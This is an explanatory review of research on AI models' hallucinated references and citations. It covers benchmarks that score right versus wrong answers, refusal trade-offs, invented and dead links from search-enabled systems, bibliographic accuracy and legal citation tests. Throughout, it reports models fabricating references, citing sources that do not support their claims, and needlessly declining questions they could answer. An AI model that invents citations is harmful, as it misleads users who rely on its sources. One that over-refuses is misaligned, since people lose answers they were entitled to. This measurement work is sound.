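| Model, November 2025 | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Score |
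|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have come fourth. They describe Claude 4.5 Haiku as one of the more reliable models because of its low hallucination rate. But when it answered, it was wrong more often than right, so a user would have had little reason to trust its answers.

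Models have improved a lot since then. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads, with 79% of questions answered correctly and a score of 67. The 12-point difference means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, is therefore about 12/21, or 57%. It still makes few errors overall because it gets so many questions right.

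Google's newest models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. A year earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI. The change in questions is unlikely to explain such a large drop, so Google has probably trained the newer models to decline to answer.

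That caution reduces the number of right answers. The top three scores all belong to versions of Claude Fable 5.2. Given its low error rate, Gemini 4 Carbon would have placed among them if it had answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly, so it must have declined, or answered only in part, about a third of the questions or more. Which model is better depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If the test deducted three points for each wrong answer instead of one, Claude Fable 5.2's score would fall from 67 to about 43, and Gemini 4 Carbon would score higher even if it had answered only half the questions correctly.

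A model doesn't need much knowledge to have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B ranks third on the current list, and MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, in an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis. Both are very small models that avoid wrong answers mostly by not answering.

When the hallucination rate is part of a larger score, a model can also lose points by giving more right answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's overall index gives up to 10 points for accuracy on this test and up to 5 for a low hallucination rate. A model with 790 right answers, 120 wrong ones and 90 refusals, roughly the rates of Claude Fable 5.2, would get 7.9 points for accuracy and 2.1 for its hallucination rate, or 10.0 in total. If it answered 30 of the 90 refused questions correctly and made no new errors, its accuracy points would rise to 8.2. But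 the same 120 errors would be divided by 180 questions instead of 210, so its hallucination-rate points would fall to 1.7 and its total to 9.9. The simpler score, right minus wrong, doesn't have this problem.

These figures don't measure how often models fabricate references. Jackson and colleagues removed questions about publishing details and page numbers, except in fields such as law where the sources are part of the subject. They also chose questions that were difficult for the leading models. The results show how readily a model answers when it lacks the facts. That tendency probably carries over to references, but the rates do not.

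### What a model gains and loses by declining

*HalluLens*, a set of tests by Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), includes questions about things that don't exist. Some have names that combine the real names of animals, plants, bacteria or medicines. Others are businesses, products and events that language models made up. A model fails if it describes the item as though it were real. The largest Llama 3.1 model rarely failed, while a small Mistral model usually did. The combined names resemble the invented titles that join two real ones, so the test is fairly similar to asking about a fabricated reference. A model that denied everything would get a perfect score on these questions, so *HalluLens* also includes questions with real answers and counts how often the model refuses to answer them.

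When two models know about the same amount, the one that declines to answer more often makes fewer errors. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other subjects, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of the subjects correctly. Llama declined to describe about 31% and got about 30% wrong, while Gemma declined less than 3% and got 58.7% wrong. Most of the answers Llama withheld would have been wrong, so its users lost few correct ones.

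GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions in the same test, so many that it is hard to believe they lacked the answer every time. Claude Opus 4.8, which refused more than half of the biomedical requests, may also have known some of the answers. A refusal hides whether the model could have answered correctly, so a test can detect these lost answers only if it includes questions that the model should be able to answer.

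*Know2Guess* (2026) separates questions that a model should answer from those it should decline. Qwen3-8B declined every question in the second group, but also 36% of those in the first. Mistral Small 3.2 declined 94% of the questions it should have declined and only 3.6% of the others. The comparison suggests that a model can decline most of the questions it should without needlessly declining many others. Mistral Small was better at telling the two kinds of question apart, while Qwen3-8B was more likely to decline either kind. Llama 3 8B declined only 11% of the questions it should have declined.

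A model can also avoid errors by giving fewer details. For *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026), a computer scientist asked models for a biography of himself, because he isn't famous and can check every fact. Thirteen of the 33 models he lists made no errors. One of them, GPT-5-nano, wrote the shortest answer. It was an eighth of the length of the longest, which came from gpt-oss-20b and contained at least ten errors. GPT-5 also made no errors, and it told the reader where to find more reliable information. The test used one prompt about one person, so small differences, such as two errors for GPT-5.1 and none for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, could easily be chance.

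A reference allows the same approach because it has separate parts. A model that recalls the title and first author but not the co-authors could give those and leave the rest blank. Most scoring rules count an incomplete reference as a failure or don't allow one, so they give developers no reason to encourage this. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model that declines to answer at least tell the user how to find the answer. For a missing reference, the model might suggest a research group, a likely journal or a good search term, any of which the user can check in a catalogue.

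## What changes when the model can search

A model with a search tool can look up a reference it is unsure of instead of guessing or declining to answer. Invented papers then become rarer, and a larger share of the errors are incomplete records or real sources that don't support the sentence citing them.

### From question to citation

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also sent the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each company.

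The model first decides whether to search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for 825 of the 1,000 prompts and GPT-5.3 for only 140. Part of the difference comes from the instructions the companies give their models. OpenAI's o4-mini searched for 634 prompts under its own instructions and for 478 under GPT-5.3's. Without a search, a model answers from parametric memory, but searching more often isn't always better. On the prompts for which each model had chosen to search, switching search off lowered an AI judge's score for factual accuracy from 3.50 to 2.81 out of 5 for GPT-5.3 but raised it from 3.29 to 3.41 for Claude. The judge came within a point of the human score in only 67% of a small sample, so the small change for Claude may mean little.

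Next, the model writes a query, usually of fewer than 15 words, and often follows it with others that add dates, places and names. A wrong detail in a query misdirects the search. If a user wants a study of sleep in night-shift nurses and the model adds the name of a researcher who didn't write it, the search may return another paper on the same subject. The model can then cite that paper with every bibliographic detail correct. The results also depend on the search engine. ChatGPT's returned about 14 web addresses per query and DeepSeek's about five. Reddit and YouTube were among the leading sites in the results for ChatGPT and Grok, but not for Claude.

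A model that can search reads the results, which may be short extracts rather than whole papers. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which models often can't open from a link, as Fan, Delsad and colleagues point out in *HALLUHARD* (2026). If the model can't open a paper, the search results may still show that it exists and roughly what it is about, but the model has to guess at the details.

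A model that can search draws on both the retrieved text and its weights when it writes an answer. It can find the right paper and still give a wrong volume number from its weights.

Finally, the model attaches a source. About 95% of the addresses that ChatGPT cited came from its search results, so most links were real, but a real link may not support the sentence it follows. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and had a language model check each one against the pages. The citation right after a claim supported it 30–46% of the time, depending on the system. Some of the other claims had support in a different citation. Between 14% and 53% had support only in a page that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. At least 15–20% had no support in any of the pages, and these claims also scored lowest for factual accuracy.

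### Invented and stale links

Search greatly reduces the number of invented URLs. Rao and colleagues cite SourceCheckup, a 2025 test of medical citations in which models without web access gave valid URLs only 40–70% of the time, while systems with retrieval avoided inventing URLs. Their own results for systems with search are less reassuring.

They tested links from ten such systems that had answered 100 research questions. They give the total as 53,090 URLs, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. The larger number probably includes URLs from other systems in the dataset that they left out of the analysis. The table shows six of the ten systems and divides their dead links into stale ones, which have an archived copy, and invented ones, which have none.

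| System | URLs | Dead | Invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The share of links that were invented ranges from 3.0% to 13.3% across the systems. Two of the systems are "deep research" agents, which search many times and write a long report. Google's agent gave about 113 links per report, of which about 15 were invented. Rao and colleagues conclude that such agents invent links more often than ordinary models with search (10.7% against 4.8%). But nearly three-quarters of the agents' links came from Google's, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight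 ordinary systems, so the conclusion depends on Google's agent.

The split between invented and stale links may also show where a system gets its addresses. A search engine lists pages that existed when it last visited them, but some have since disappeared, so a system that copies addresses from search results should give a few stale links. Four OpenAI models gave none: every one of their dead links lacked a saved copy, which suggests that the models were writing the addresses themselves.

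Each of these four models gave only 296 to 402 URLs, but together they had about 109 dead links, too many for the pattern to be chance. A shared quirk could still explain the pattern. For example, if a system adds tracking text to the end of each address, the archive may hold the page under a slightly different address, so a lookup finds no copy.

The other half of the diagnostic is weaker. Rao and colleagues treat stale links as evidence of real retrieval, but a model could recall a stale link from memory, because training text contains many addresses that no longer work.

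The logs that Amani and colleagues collected show what each search returned. The researchers applied a similar test to the links that the chatbots cited. The test labelled 2.0% of the links that ChatGPT took from its search results as invented, compared with only 1.0% of the links that were not in the results. The model can't have invented links that a search returned, so the mislabelled ones presumably led to real pages that nobody had archived. For the other systems, the test labelled between 0.1% and 1.8% of the links from search results as invented.

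False alarms of up to two percentage points would account for much of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 3.0% but only a little of the 13.3% for Google's agent. The older study, by Rao and colleagues, may need a larger correction because it counted timeouts and several other error codes as failures, whereas Amani and colleagues counted only explicit reports that a page doesn't exist.

Newer systems also appear to invent fewer links. When Amani and colleagues sent their 1,000 prompts, the test flagged one of GPT-5.3's 534 cited links and six of Grok 4.3's 4,406.

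A model that can search may start inventing references again when a user asks for more than the search can find. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a study in cardiology, found no invented references in lists of up to ten. In longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%), all of them after the eleventh place. Nine were on one emerging topic for which the researchers had requested 22 articles. Probably the search ran out of suitable papers and the model made up the rest. But *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found invented citations from every chat tool except OpenEvidence, a specialised medical product, and these usually began with the first answer.

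### Removing dead links

A program can check links before the user sees them. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that runs a simpler version of the study's link test. The models could call it as they worked and replace any link that failed. On 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

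The true figures are probably somewhat higher. The tool could not classify 10–20% of the links, mainly because sites blocked or limited automated requests. If 11% of those links were dead, as in the researchers' browser check, the figures would rise by one or two percentage points. A more detailed breakdown in the study also lists 2.4% of GPT-5.1's links as stale or invented, four times the headline figure, though this may include addresses that the model proposed and later dropped. The repair clearly works, but "a few percent at most" is a safer description than "below 1%".

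How much the tool helps also depends on the model. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, had the same tool, but 7.5% of its links were still dead. It kept proposing addresses that the tool had just flagged, in some cases for 14 rounds.

A link that opens can still lead to the wrong page. In *Differences in link hallucination and source comprehension across different large language models*, Caulfield asked several chatbots about a well-known trial of ADHD treatments. Gemini 2.5 named a real 2017 paper from a child psychology journal, but its link led to a paper on dentistry. A program that only checks whether pages open would have accepted that link. Caulfield counted nine dead or mismatched links from Gemini 2.5, seven from GPT-4.1 and none from o3. Gemini's first ten or so links were good and the later ones much worse, which resembles the pattern in the cardiology study. The test used only one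 question and an unusually long custom prompt, so it doesn't show how common these errors are.

### Records for 931 papers

Rao and Callison-Burch tested whole bibliographic entries rather than links. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with search on, for an entry for each of 931 papers, and scored up to nine fields per entry. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field.

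The errors cluster in some entries, since more entries were fully correct than the roughly 23% expected if errors had been spread at random. Most errors are omissions. The models left out 10.1% of the fields, got 3.5% partly right, invented 1.8% and took 1.0% from a different paper. Of the 2,793 entries, 14 had three or more fields from another work. In tests without search, models often invent the whole paper.

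Author scoring was generous because it required only the first author's surname, which the prompt usually supplied. Requiring every surname lowered author accuracy from 90.7% to 79.6%, so the share of fully correct entries would also be lower under that rule.

The models did best on popular papers:

| Group | Fields correct | GPT-5, entries fully correct | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
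| Popular | 92.7% | 60.3% | 68.2% | 64.1% |
| Low-citation | 82.0% | 42.7% | 49.0% | 49.6% |
| Recent | 65.0% | 23.0% | 28.8% | 39.3% |

### Memory or the search index?

Field accuracy is 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. Rao and Callison-Burch take this as a sign that the models rely heavily on parametric memory even when they can search. On this reading, a model recalls most of a popular paper's record, and search only partly makes up for the missing memory when the paper is recent.

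But recent papers may also be missing from search indexes, and the study's data suggest that this greatly affects accuracy. GPT-5 got 59.7% of the fields right for AI papers from 2025 and 34.6% for those from 2026. Its knowledge ends in October 2024, so it should have had no memory of either group. The researchers attribute the drop to the time search engines take to index new papers.

Gemini 3 Flash has a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, yet it got 83.4% of the fields right for recent papers, compared with 56.9% for GPT-5. On popular papers, the two models were less than two percentage points apart. Gemini uses Google Search, and a more complete or more current index would explain its lead on recent papers much better than a difference in memory would.

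The records a model finds for recent papers may also be incomplete, because journals often put an article online before they assign it a volume and page range. Accuracy for page numbers fell from 93.2% for popular papers to 41.4% for recent ones, the largest drop of any citation field.

The low-citation group is a better test of memory, since most of its papers have been available long enough to be indexed. The models got 82.0% of the fields right for this group, 10.7 points lower than for the popular papers. That gap is well under half the one the researchers emphasise. Memory may not explain all of it, because fewer web pages repeat the details of an obscure paper, which makes it harder to find by searching. Running the same prompts with search switched off would separate the two effects, but the study doesn't include such a run.

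### Copying the record from a database

A model that finds a paper can still make a mistake in any field when it writes out the record. Rao and Callison-Burch tried to avoid this with clibib, a program that takes an identifier such as a DOI and fetches the matching record from databases through the Zotero Translation Server.

In the most successful version, the program fetched the record, and the model then used it to correct its earlier entry. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and field accuracy rose from 83.6% to 91.5%. The revision introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct.

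However, the program looked up each paper using the URL or DOI from the researchers' dataset. A user who knows only a title and an author doesn't have these. In another version, GPT-5 and Claude had to find the identifier themselves before calling the program. GPT-5 then got 69.2% of its entries fully correct, up from 46.1%, and Claude got 70.4%, up from 53.0%, though the models introduced errors into 4.8% of the fields that had been correct. About 70% is therefore a better estimate of what a user could expect from these models.

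The same service also supplied much of the answer key, which favours the program. The researchers reply that the gains were larger in the three disciplines where they checked the key against a second database. This reply is only partly convincing, because in quantum computing the second database matched just 22 of 250 papers.

Accuracy may improve further if software, rather than the model, produces the final entry. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a 2026 experiment by Szeider with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 104 computer science papers. With web search alone, 28.2% of the entries were perfect, compared with 82.7% when the software exported the record directly from the database.

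Copying can't help much if the model has found the wrong paper. When the models searched for themselves, the program fixed 49.2% of the missing fields but only 14.9% of the fields that came from another work.

### Whether the source supports the claim

Even a fully accurate reference doesn't show that the source says what the answer claims. Fan and colleagues tested this with 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two questions from a second model. For the first three subjects, the instructions required a citation for every factual claim. The judge found the cited source, read the full text where it could, and decided whether the reference was right and whether the source contained the claim. For programming, the judge looked for invented packages and functions instead.

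In one example, a model cited the correct paper for the statement that the SimpleQA questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper says nearly the opposite, because the questions were chosen to have answers that should not change over time. A check of only the title and authors would have missed the error.

For questions about research papers, search fixed most of the bad references but far fewer of the unsupported claims:

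| Model | Wrong reference, no search | With search | Unsupported claim, no search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

After allowing for claims that failed both checks, the source didn't support about half of GPT-5.2's claims that had a correct reference, and about a quarter of Opus 4.5's. The gap may reflect the kinds of sources the models cited rather than how carefully they read them. Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 more research papers, and an encyclopedia page is easier to open and summarise than a PDF.

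Across all four subjects, the failure rate with search was 30.2% for Opus 4.5 and 38.2% for GPT-5.2. Search helped least in law, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 33.5% without search to 35.6% with it. The judge agreed with human readers on 87.9% of a sample of about 120 claims, while two human readers agreed with each other on 92.5%. The failure rates could therefore be off by several points, but that would not change the main result. Both models date from late 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

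Tests of research agents give higher scores. Rao and colleagues took their links from DRBench, a collection of reports. They report that the share of DRBench citations in which the cited page supported the claim ranged from 78% (OpenAI Deep Research) to 94% (Claude with search). In DRACO, a 2026 test based on questions from users of the search product Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The results differ partly because the tests use different questions. Fan and colleagues chose specialised subjects, and half of their research questions came from papers with 5 to 30 citations.

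Rao and colleagues also point out that testing whether a page supports a claim requires a working link. About 10% of the links from OpenAI's agent were dead. If the 78% covers only pages that opened, then about 70% of all its citations led to a page that supported the claim (0.90 × 0.78). *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) describes a program that measures such failures separately. It pairs each link in a report with the sentence it follows, fetches the page and scores the pair on three dimensions.

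*CiteME*, a 2024 test, removes a reference from an excerpt, and the model must identify the cited paper from the claim. Rao and colleagues report that language models on their own scored 4–18%, an agent with search tools scored 35%, and human experts scored about 70%. By January 2026, a system called CiteGuard, which also retrieves papers, had reached 68%. Some of that rise could come from memory, since a newer model may have been trained on the published passage with its reference in place.

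### Signs of memory in a search-assisted answer

When a model can search, its test score can't be neatly divided into what it remembered and what it found, though individual answers can sometimes be traced to one or the other. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, GPT-5 wrote 49 entries without searching, 48 of them for popular papers, and got 85.1% of the fields right. It must have memorised a good deal about these papers, since those answers came from its weights. But it averaged 91.7% on all popular papers, so it might have done better to search for these too.

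Search logs provide a second kind of evidence. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, ChatGPT cited 8,930 addresses that its searches had not returned, about 5% of the total, and 89% of these worked. The model probably produced many of them from memory, although users may have pasted some in. They are weak evidence that it had memorised particular addresses, because most led to Wikipedia, where the address can be worked out from the article's title.

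Even when a citation is correct and its link appears in the log, the model may not have taken the claim from that page. It may have written the claim from memory and then attached a page that seemed to match. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wallat and others in which up to 57% of citations were of this kind.

To find out whether a model copies a citation detail from a search result or recalls it from memory, a tester could alter the page that the search returns. For example, Walters and Wilder's article is in volume 13 of its journal. If the retrieved page gave the volume as 31, a model that wrote "31" would be copying, and one that wrote "13" would almost certainly be using its memory.

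## Whether citation recall shows understanding

A model that gives the right volume number for an article has usually either looked it up or memorised it. Further tests are needed to judge reliably whether the model understands the research, regardless of whether its references are correct or invented.

### What a test of understanding could measure

Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is true from understanding why it is true. A person can know a fact just because someone reliable said so. In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills argues that understanding also requires abilities such as following an explanation, giving it in one's own words, and working out what would be true in a similar case where the reasons differ. On this view, understanding comes in degrees, and a tester can look for it by setting tasks that use these abilities.

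The table applies this idea to Walters and Wilder's 2023 study, which found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated.

| Ability | Question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the result | Why do invented references look so convincing? | The model writes likely names and titles without consulting a catalogue |
| Applying it | A student takes 20 references from GPT-4 on similar topics. How many are probably invented? | About four |
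| Seeing what follows | A tutor checks five GPT-3.5 references from different essays. How likely is at least one fake? | About 98% |
| Spotting a false version | Did GPT-4 invent a larger share than GPT-3.5? | No, a much smaller one |

Nobody needs the article number, 14045, to answer these questions, and someone who knew it could get all four wrong.

Some philosophers would say that even perfect answers don't prove understanding. In John Searle's 1980 "Chinese room" argument, a man who reads no Chinese follows a rulebook so well that his written replies pass for a native speaker's. Searle concludes that producing the right answers isn't enough for understanding. No test of answers can settle that dispute, but tests can measure the abilities themselves, which are what chatbot users rely on.

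### Two reasons to doubt the link

A correct reference may be a memorised string. In Niimi's test, GPT-4.1 listed all 12 of the original vision transformer paper's authors, but a model can do that without understanding the paper if the names appeared together often enough in its training data. Court filings show the practical risk. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that a public tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, and that in 933 of them a filing cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. AI may not have caused all of these errors, since lawyers also misread cases without it.

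Conversely, a model may know a finding but not its source, as people often do. Most adults know that smoking causes lung cancer, but very few could cite a study that showed it. Psychologists call the extreme form source amnesia. In a 1984 experiment, Daniel Schacter, Joanne Harbluk and Donald McLachlan told made-up facts to patients with severe memory disorders. Minutes later the patients could often repeat a fact but didn't remember that anyone had just told them.

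A model that can't recall the source of a finding is only partly comparable to a person who has forgotten it. The person once knew the source, but the model may have learned the finding from news stories and lecture notes that never gave a full reference. The person will also usually say "I read it somewhere", while many models will supply an author, a year and a journal anyway.

### Facts that need storing and skills that don't

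Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives a reason to expect memory for references and skill at using them to develop separately. A model can compress some of what it learns. Once it has learned how to add, for example, it doesn't need to store the sum of every pair of numbers. But it can't work out the year a particular bridge opened from a rule. Even if it can narrow the year down to between 1500 and 2025, it needs about nine more bits to pick the right one. Allen-Zhu and Li (a different Li) estimate that a model's weights hold only about two bits per parameter, so storing more facts like this requires a larger model. Better training, by contrast, can fit more skill into the same number of weights.

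Li assembled 1,400 questions to measure stored knowledge, with 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask when a university, journal or bridge was founded or opened. Another 345 name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. These 345 questions are close to a citation test. A model gets half a mark if it gives the right field but no real supporting detail.

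Six models of increasing strength determined the tiers. A question went into the third tier, for example, if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. Questions that none of the six could answer went into the seventh tier.

Li then tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of model size:

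accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters) + constant

A model with ten times as many parameters scored about 16 percentage points higher. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy among these models (R² = 0.910).

Two further results suggest that the questions measure memory rather than skill. Li compared 30 models with and without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 2.3 points on average, with effects ranging from a loss of 11.0 points to a gain of 17.3. The effect was largest for moderately obscure facts and disappeared in the seventh tier. As in the study by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning seems to help a model recall facts it has stored, but it can't supply facts the model never learned.

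The other result is that, among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models recalled no more than older ones of the same size. The estimated gain was 0.13 points a month, with a plausible range that includes zero. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models of a given size gained about two points a month. Some of that gain may come from training aimed at such questions, but the two trends still differ greatly.

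A developer could make a model much better at explaining and using research without making it any better at recalling references. Recalling a paper's PMID depends almost entirely on memorization, but recalling its main finding depends less on it, because someone who knows the field can often guess the finding from the title.

### How far to trust the probes

Li also uses the formula in reverse to estimate the size of closed models from their scores, but these estimates are much less reliable. The 90% range runs from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. A tenfold difference in size changes the score by only 16 points, so a score that is 8 points too low makes a model look about a third of its actual size.

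Refusals can easily cause errors of that size, because a refused question counts the same as a wrong one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 51.1%. The older model refused 15% of fifth-tier questions and the newer one refused 85%. The drop in score would imply that Sonnet 4 is more than 20 times smaller than its predecessor, which is hard to believe. Claude Opus 4.8, another model that often refuses, also scores well below Opus 4.6. Li treats such scores as lower limits on what a model knows.

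An independent check of an earlier version, *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026), found more serious problems. It flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, often because two researchers share a name, and showed that the code set negative scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that he had produced the study in about four days with AI agents and that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revised version drops 89 questions, no longer penalises wrong answers, and puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

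So the size estimates deserve little weight. But the most important finding here, that recall doesn't improve over time at a fixed size, held up in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC ran.

### What models know about journal articles

Models can also recall one fact about something and get another wrong. For well-known institutions and places, the models in Li's study got the name right 73% of the time and the founding year 47%. Thelwall's *Do Large Language Models Know Basic Facts about Journal Articles?* found similar gaps for research papers. He gave GPT-4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 64,055 articles from 2021 and asked it to guess each one's journal, year, first author's institution and citation count, without searching. He asked for guesses because the model often left fields blank when he told it to report the facts. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions for the year's most cited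 articles and for a set of uncited ones.

| Correct answers | GPT-4o-mini, highly cited | GPT-4o-mini, uncited | GPT-4.1, highly cited | GPT-4.1, uncited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | 32.6% | 2.7% | 56.8% | 6.4% |
| Year | 48.4% | 29.8% | 57.0% | 21.5% |
| Institution | 13.6% | 6.7% | 18.5% | 8.0% |

Some of the correct answers may also be guesses based on the article's subject. GPT-4o-mini identified the journal for 42% of articles in *Physical Review B*, far more than for the other large journals, but it named *Physical Review Letters* for half of them. When it could not identify an author's institution, it often wrote "University of XYZ".

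Thelwall cites earlier studies in which GPT-4o-mini scored the quality of articles from their titles and abstracts. Its scores correlated positively with experts' scores in all or nearly all fields. He argues that since the model rarely recognises an article, its scores must come mainly from the text. This is good evidence that a model can assess a paper without knowing its record, but weaker evidence that it understands the paper, because it could be responding to surface cues such as the phrase "randomised control trial".

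Thelwall goes further and suggests that models don't recognise articles as distinct things, but his test can't show that. In a bibliography the journal's name comes straight after the title, while his prompt put the question first and a whole abstract after the title. A model might fail his question and still complete a half-written reference to the same paper. A wrong fact is also a poor guide to what someone understands. Thelwall's paper gives Lagos as the capital of Nigeria, although Abuja has been the capital since 1991, and this mistake has no bearing on how well he understands language models.

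### Whether invented references fit the topic

A model that knows a field but cannot recall its sources might still invent references on relevant topics. Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) tested this with 10,000 published papers in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*. They gave GPT-4o each paper's title, authors, year, journal and abstract, and asked for as many references as the paper had. About 43% of the roughly 274,500 references GPT-4o generated matched a real work in their database.

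The researchers converted titles and abstracts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then used these to measure how similar each reference was to the paper it was meant for. GPT-4o's references were about as similar as the human authors' references, and much more similar than random references from the same field. The invented references were slightly more similar than the real ones.

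That last result counts against treating the similarity as evidence of understanding. The prompt contained the abstract, so a title that rearranged the abstract's words would score very well. Human authors also cite papers on statistical methods and older theories, whose titles have little in common with their own. Algaba and colleagues also suspect that the model fits its invented titles too closely to the abstract.

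They also compared how the references cite one another. Works in a human bibliography tend to be linked because later ones cite earlier ones, and GPT-4o's references had a similar pattern of links. GPT-4o had not simply memorised the bibliographies, since only 8.8% of its real references appeared in the corresponding paper's bibliography. But the comparison covers only references that exist, because an invented paper has no citation links. The result therefore doesn't show that fabricated references fit sensibly into the literature.

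Fame may also explain part of the pattern. More than 60% of the real works GPT-4o named were among the top 1% most cited in their field and year, and such works are likely to be linked to many others. The random lists came from shuffling human references, which are less famous on average. A fairer comparison would use random works cited as often as the model's.

Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, used the same papers to test whether software could distinguish the model's reference lists from human ones. A classifier that used only the pattern of links was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A more powerful classifier that also used the meaning of the titles was right 93% of the time. The results with Claude Sonnet 4.5 were similar, though a simpler classifier that used titles distinguished its lists only about 77% of the time.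 So the model's choices differ from human ones in content, even if the networks look alike. About 6% of GPT-4o's suggestions were published after the paper they were meant for. These aren't strictly errors, because the prompt asked only for relevant references, but a person compiling a bibliography would have left most of them out.

### From a case's existence to its meaning

Court decisions allow a more direct comparison, because a tester can ask questions of varying depth about the same case. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on 14 tasks about American federal cases, using 5,000 cases from each of three levels of court.

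| What the model had to supply | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether the case exists | Best results, partly because the models tended to say yes to any case |
| Its court, citation or author | More errors |
| A quotation, or whether the court affirmed or reversed | Far more errors |
| Whether two cases agree | Wrong about half the time |
| The core legal question | Wrong at least 59% of the time |
| The central holding, meaning the rule the case stands for | Wrong at least 63% of the time |

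No database holds the right answers for the last two tasks, so the researchers asked each question twice and had GPT-4 look for contradictions. Two contradictory answers can't both be right. This method misses wrong answers that a model repeats, so the figures are minimums.

The result for pairs of cases is worse than it looks. The cases agreed in 57% of the pairs, so a program that always answered "agree" would have been wrong only 43% of the time.

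These models seemed to have learned the labels of cases but little of the law in them, though the deeper tasks also demand more memory. To determine whether two decisions agree, a model has to recall both and then compare them, and it could fail at either step. Dahl and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they measured legal knowledge rather than legal reasoning.

Some questions also had false premises, such as asking for the year in which a court overruled a case that had never been overruled. Most of the models often accepted the premise. Llama 2 rarely did, but this was often because it denied that the case or the judge existed, so it got credit for rejecting the premise even though it had the facts wrong.

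Later work separates memory from comparison more clearly. Princeton CITP inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts, most of them from real legal briefs, and let GPT-5 search legal databases and the web to find them. GPT-5 caught 84% of the cases in which a real, correctly cited decision didn't support the claim, far more than the 2024 results would suggest, although the published summary doesn't report how many sound citations it wrongly flagged. It caught only 18% of wrong page references, because free databases often leave out the official page numbers. A reader who saw only the overall score might have blamed those misses on the model's reasoning.

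When GPT-5.1 drafted legal documents in the same project, it gave false citations 6.57% of the time, more often than the best GPT-4o version. This rate can't be compared with the error rates from 2024, because a model that drafts a document can choose cases it recalls well.

Demir's October 2026 test has 5,314 questions, each containing a passage from a court opinion that cites an earlier case. The model has to pick what the earlier case held from five options, and Gemini 3.8 Flash got 88.2% right. Demir then replaced the correct holding in 1,670 questions with a similar one from another case, and added "none of these" as a sixth option to every question. When the correct holding was missing, Gemini still chose a wrong one 37.8% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini did so 85.6% of the time. A model can evidently find the best option in a list without detecting that every holding listed is wrong.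 Demir used low reasoning settings, so the models might have done better with higher ones.

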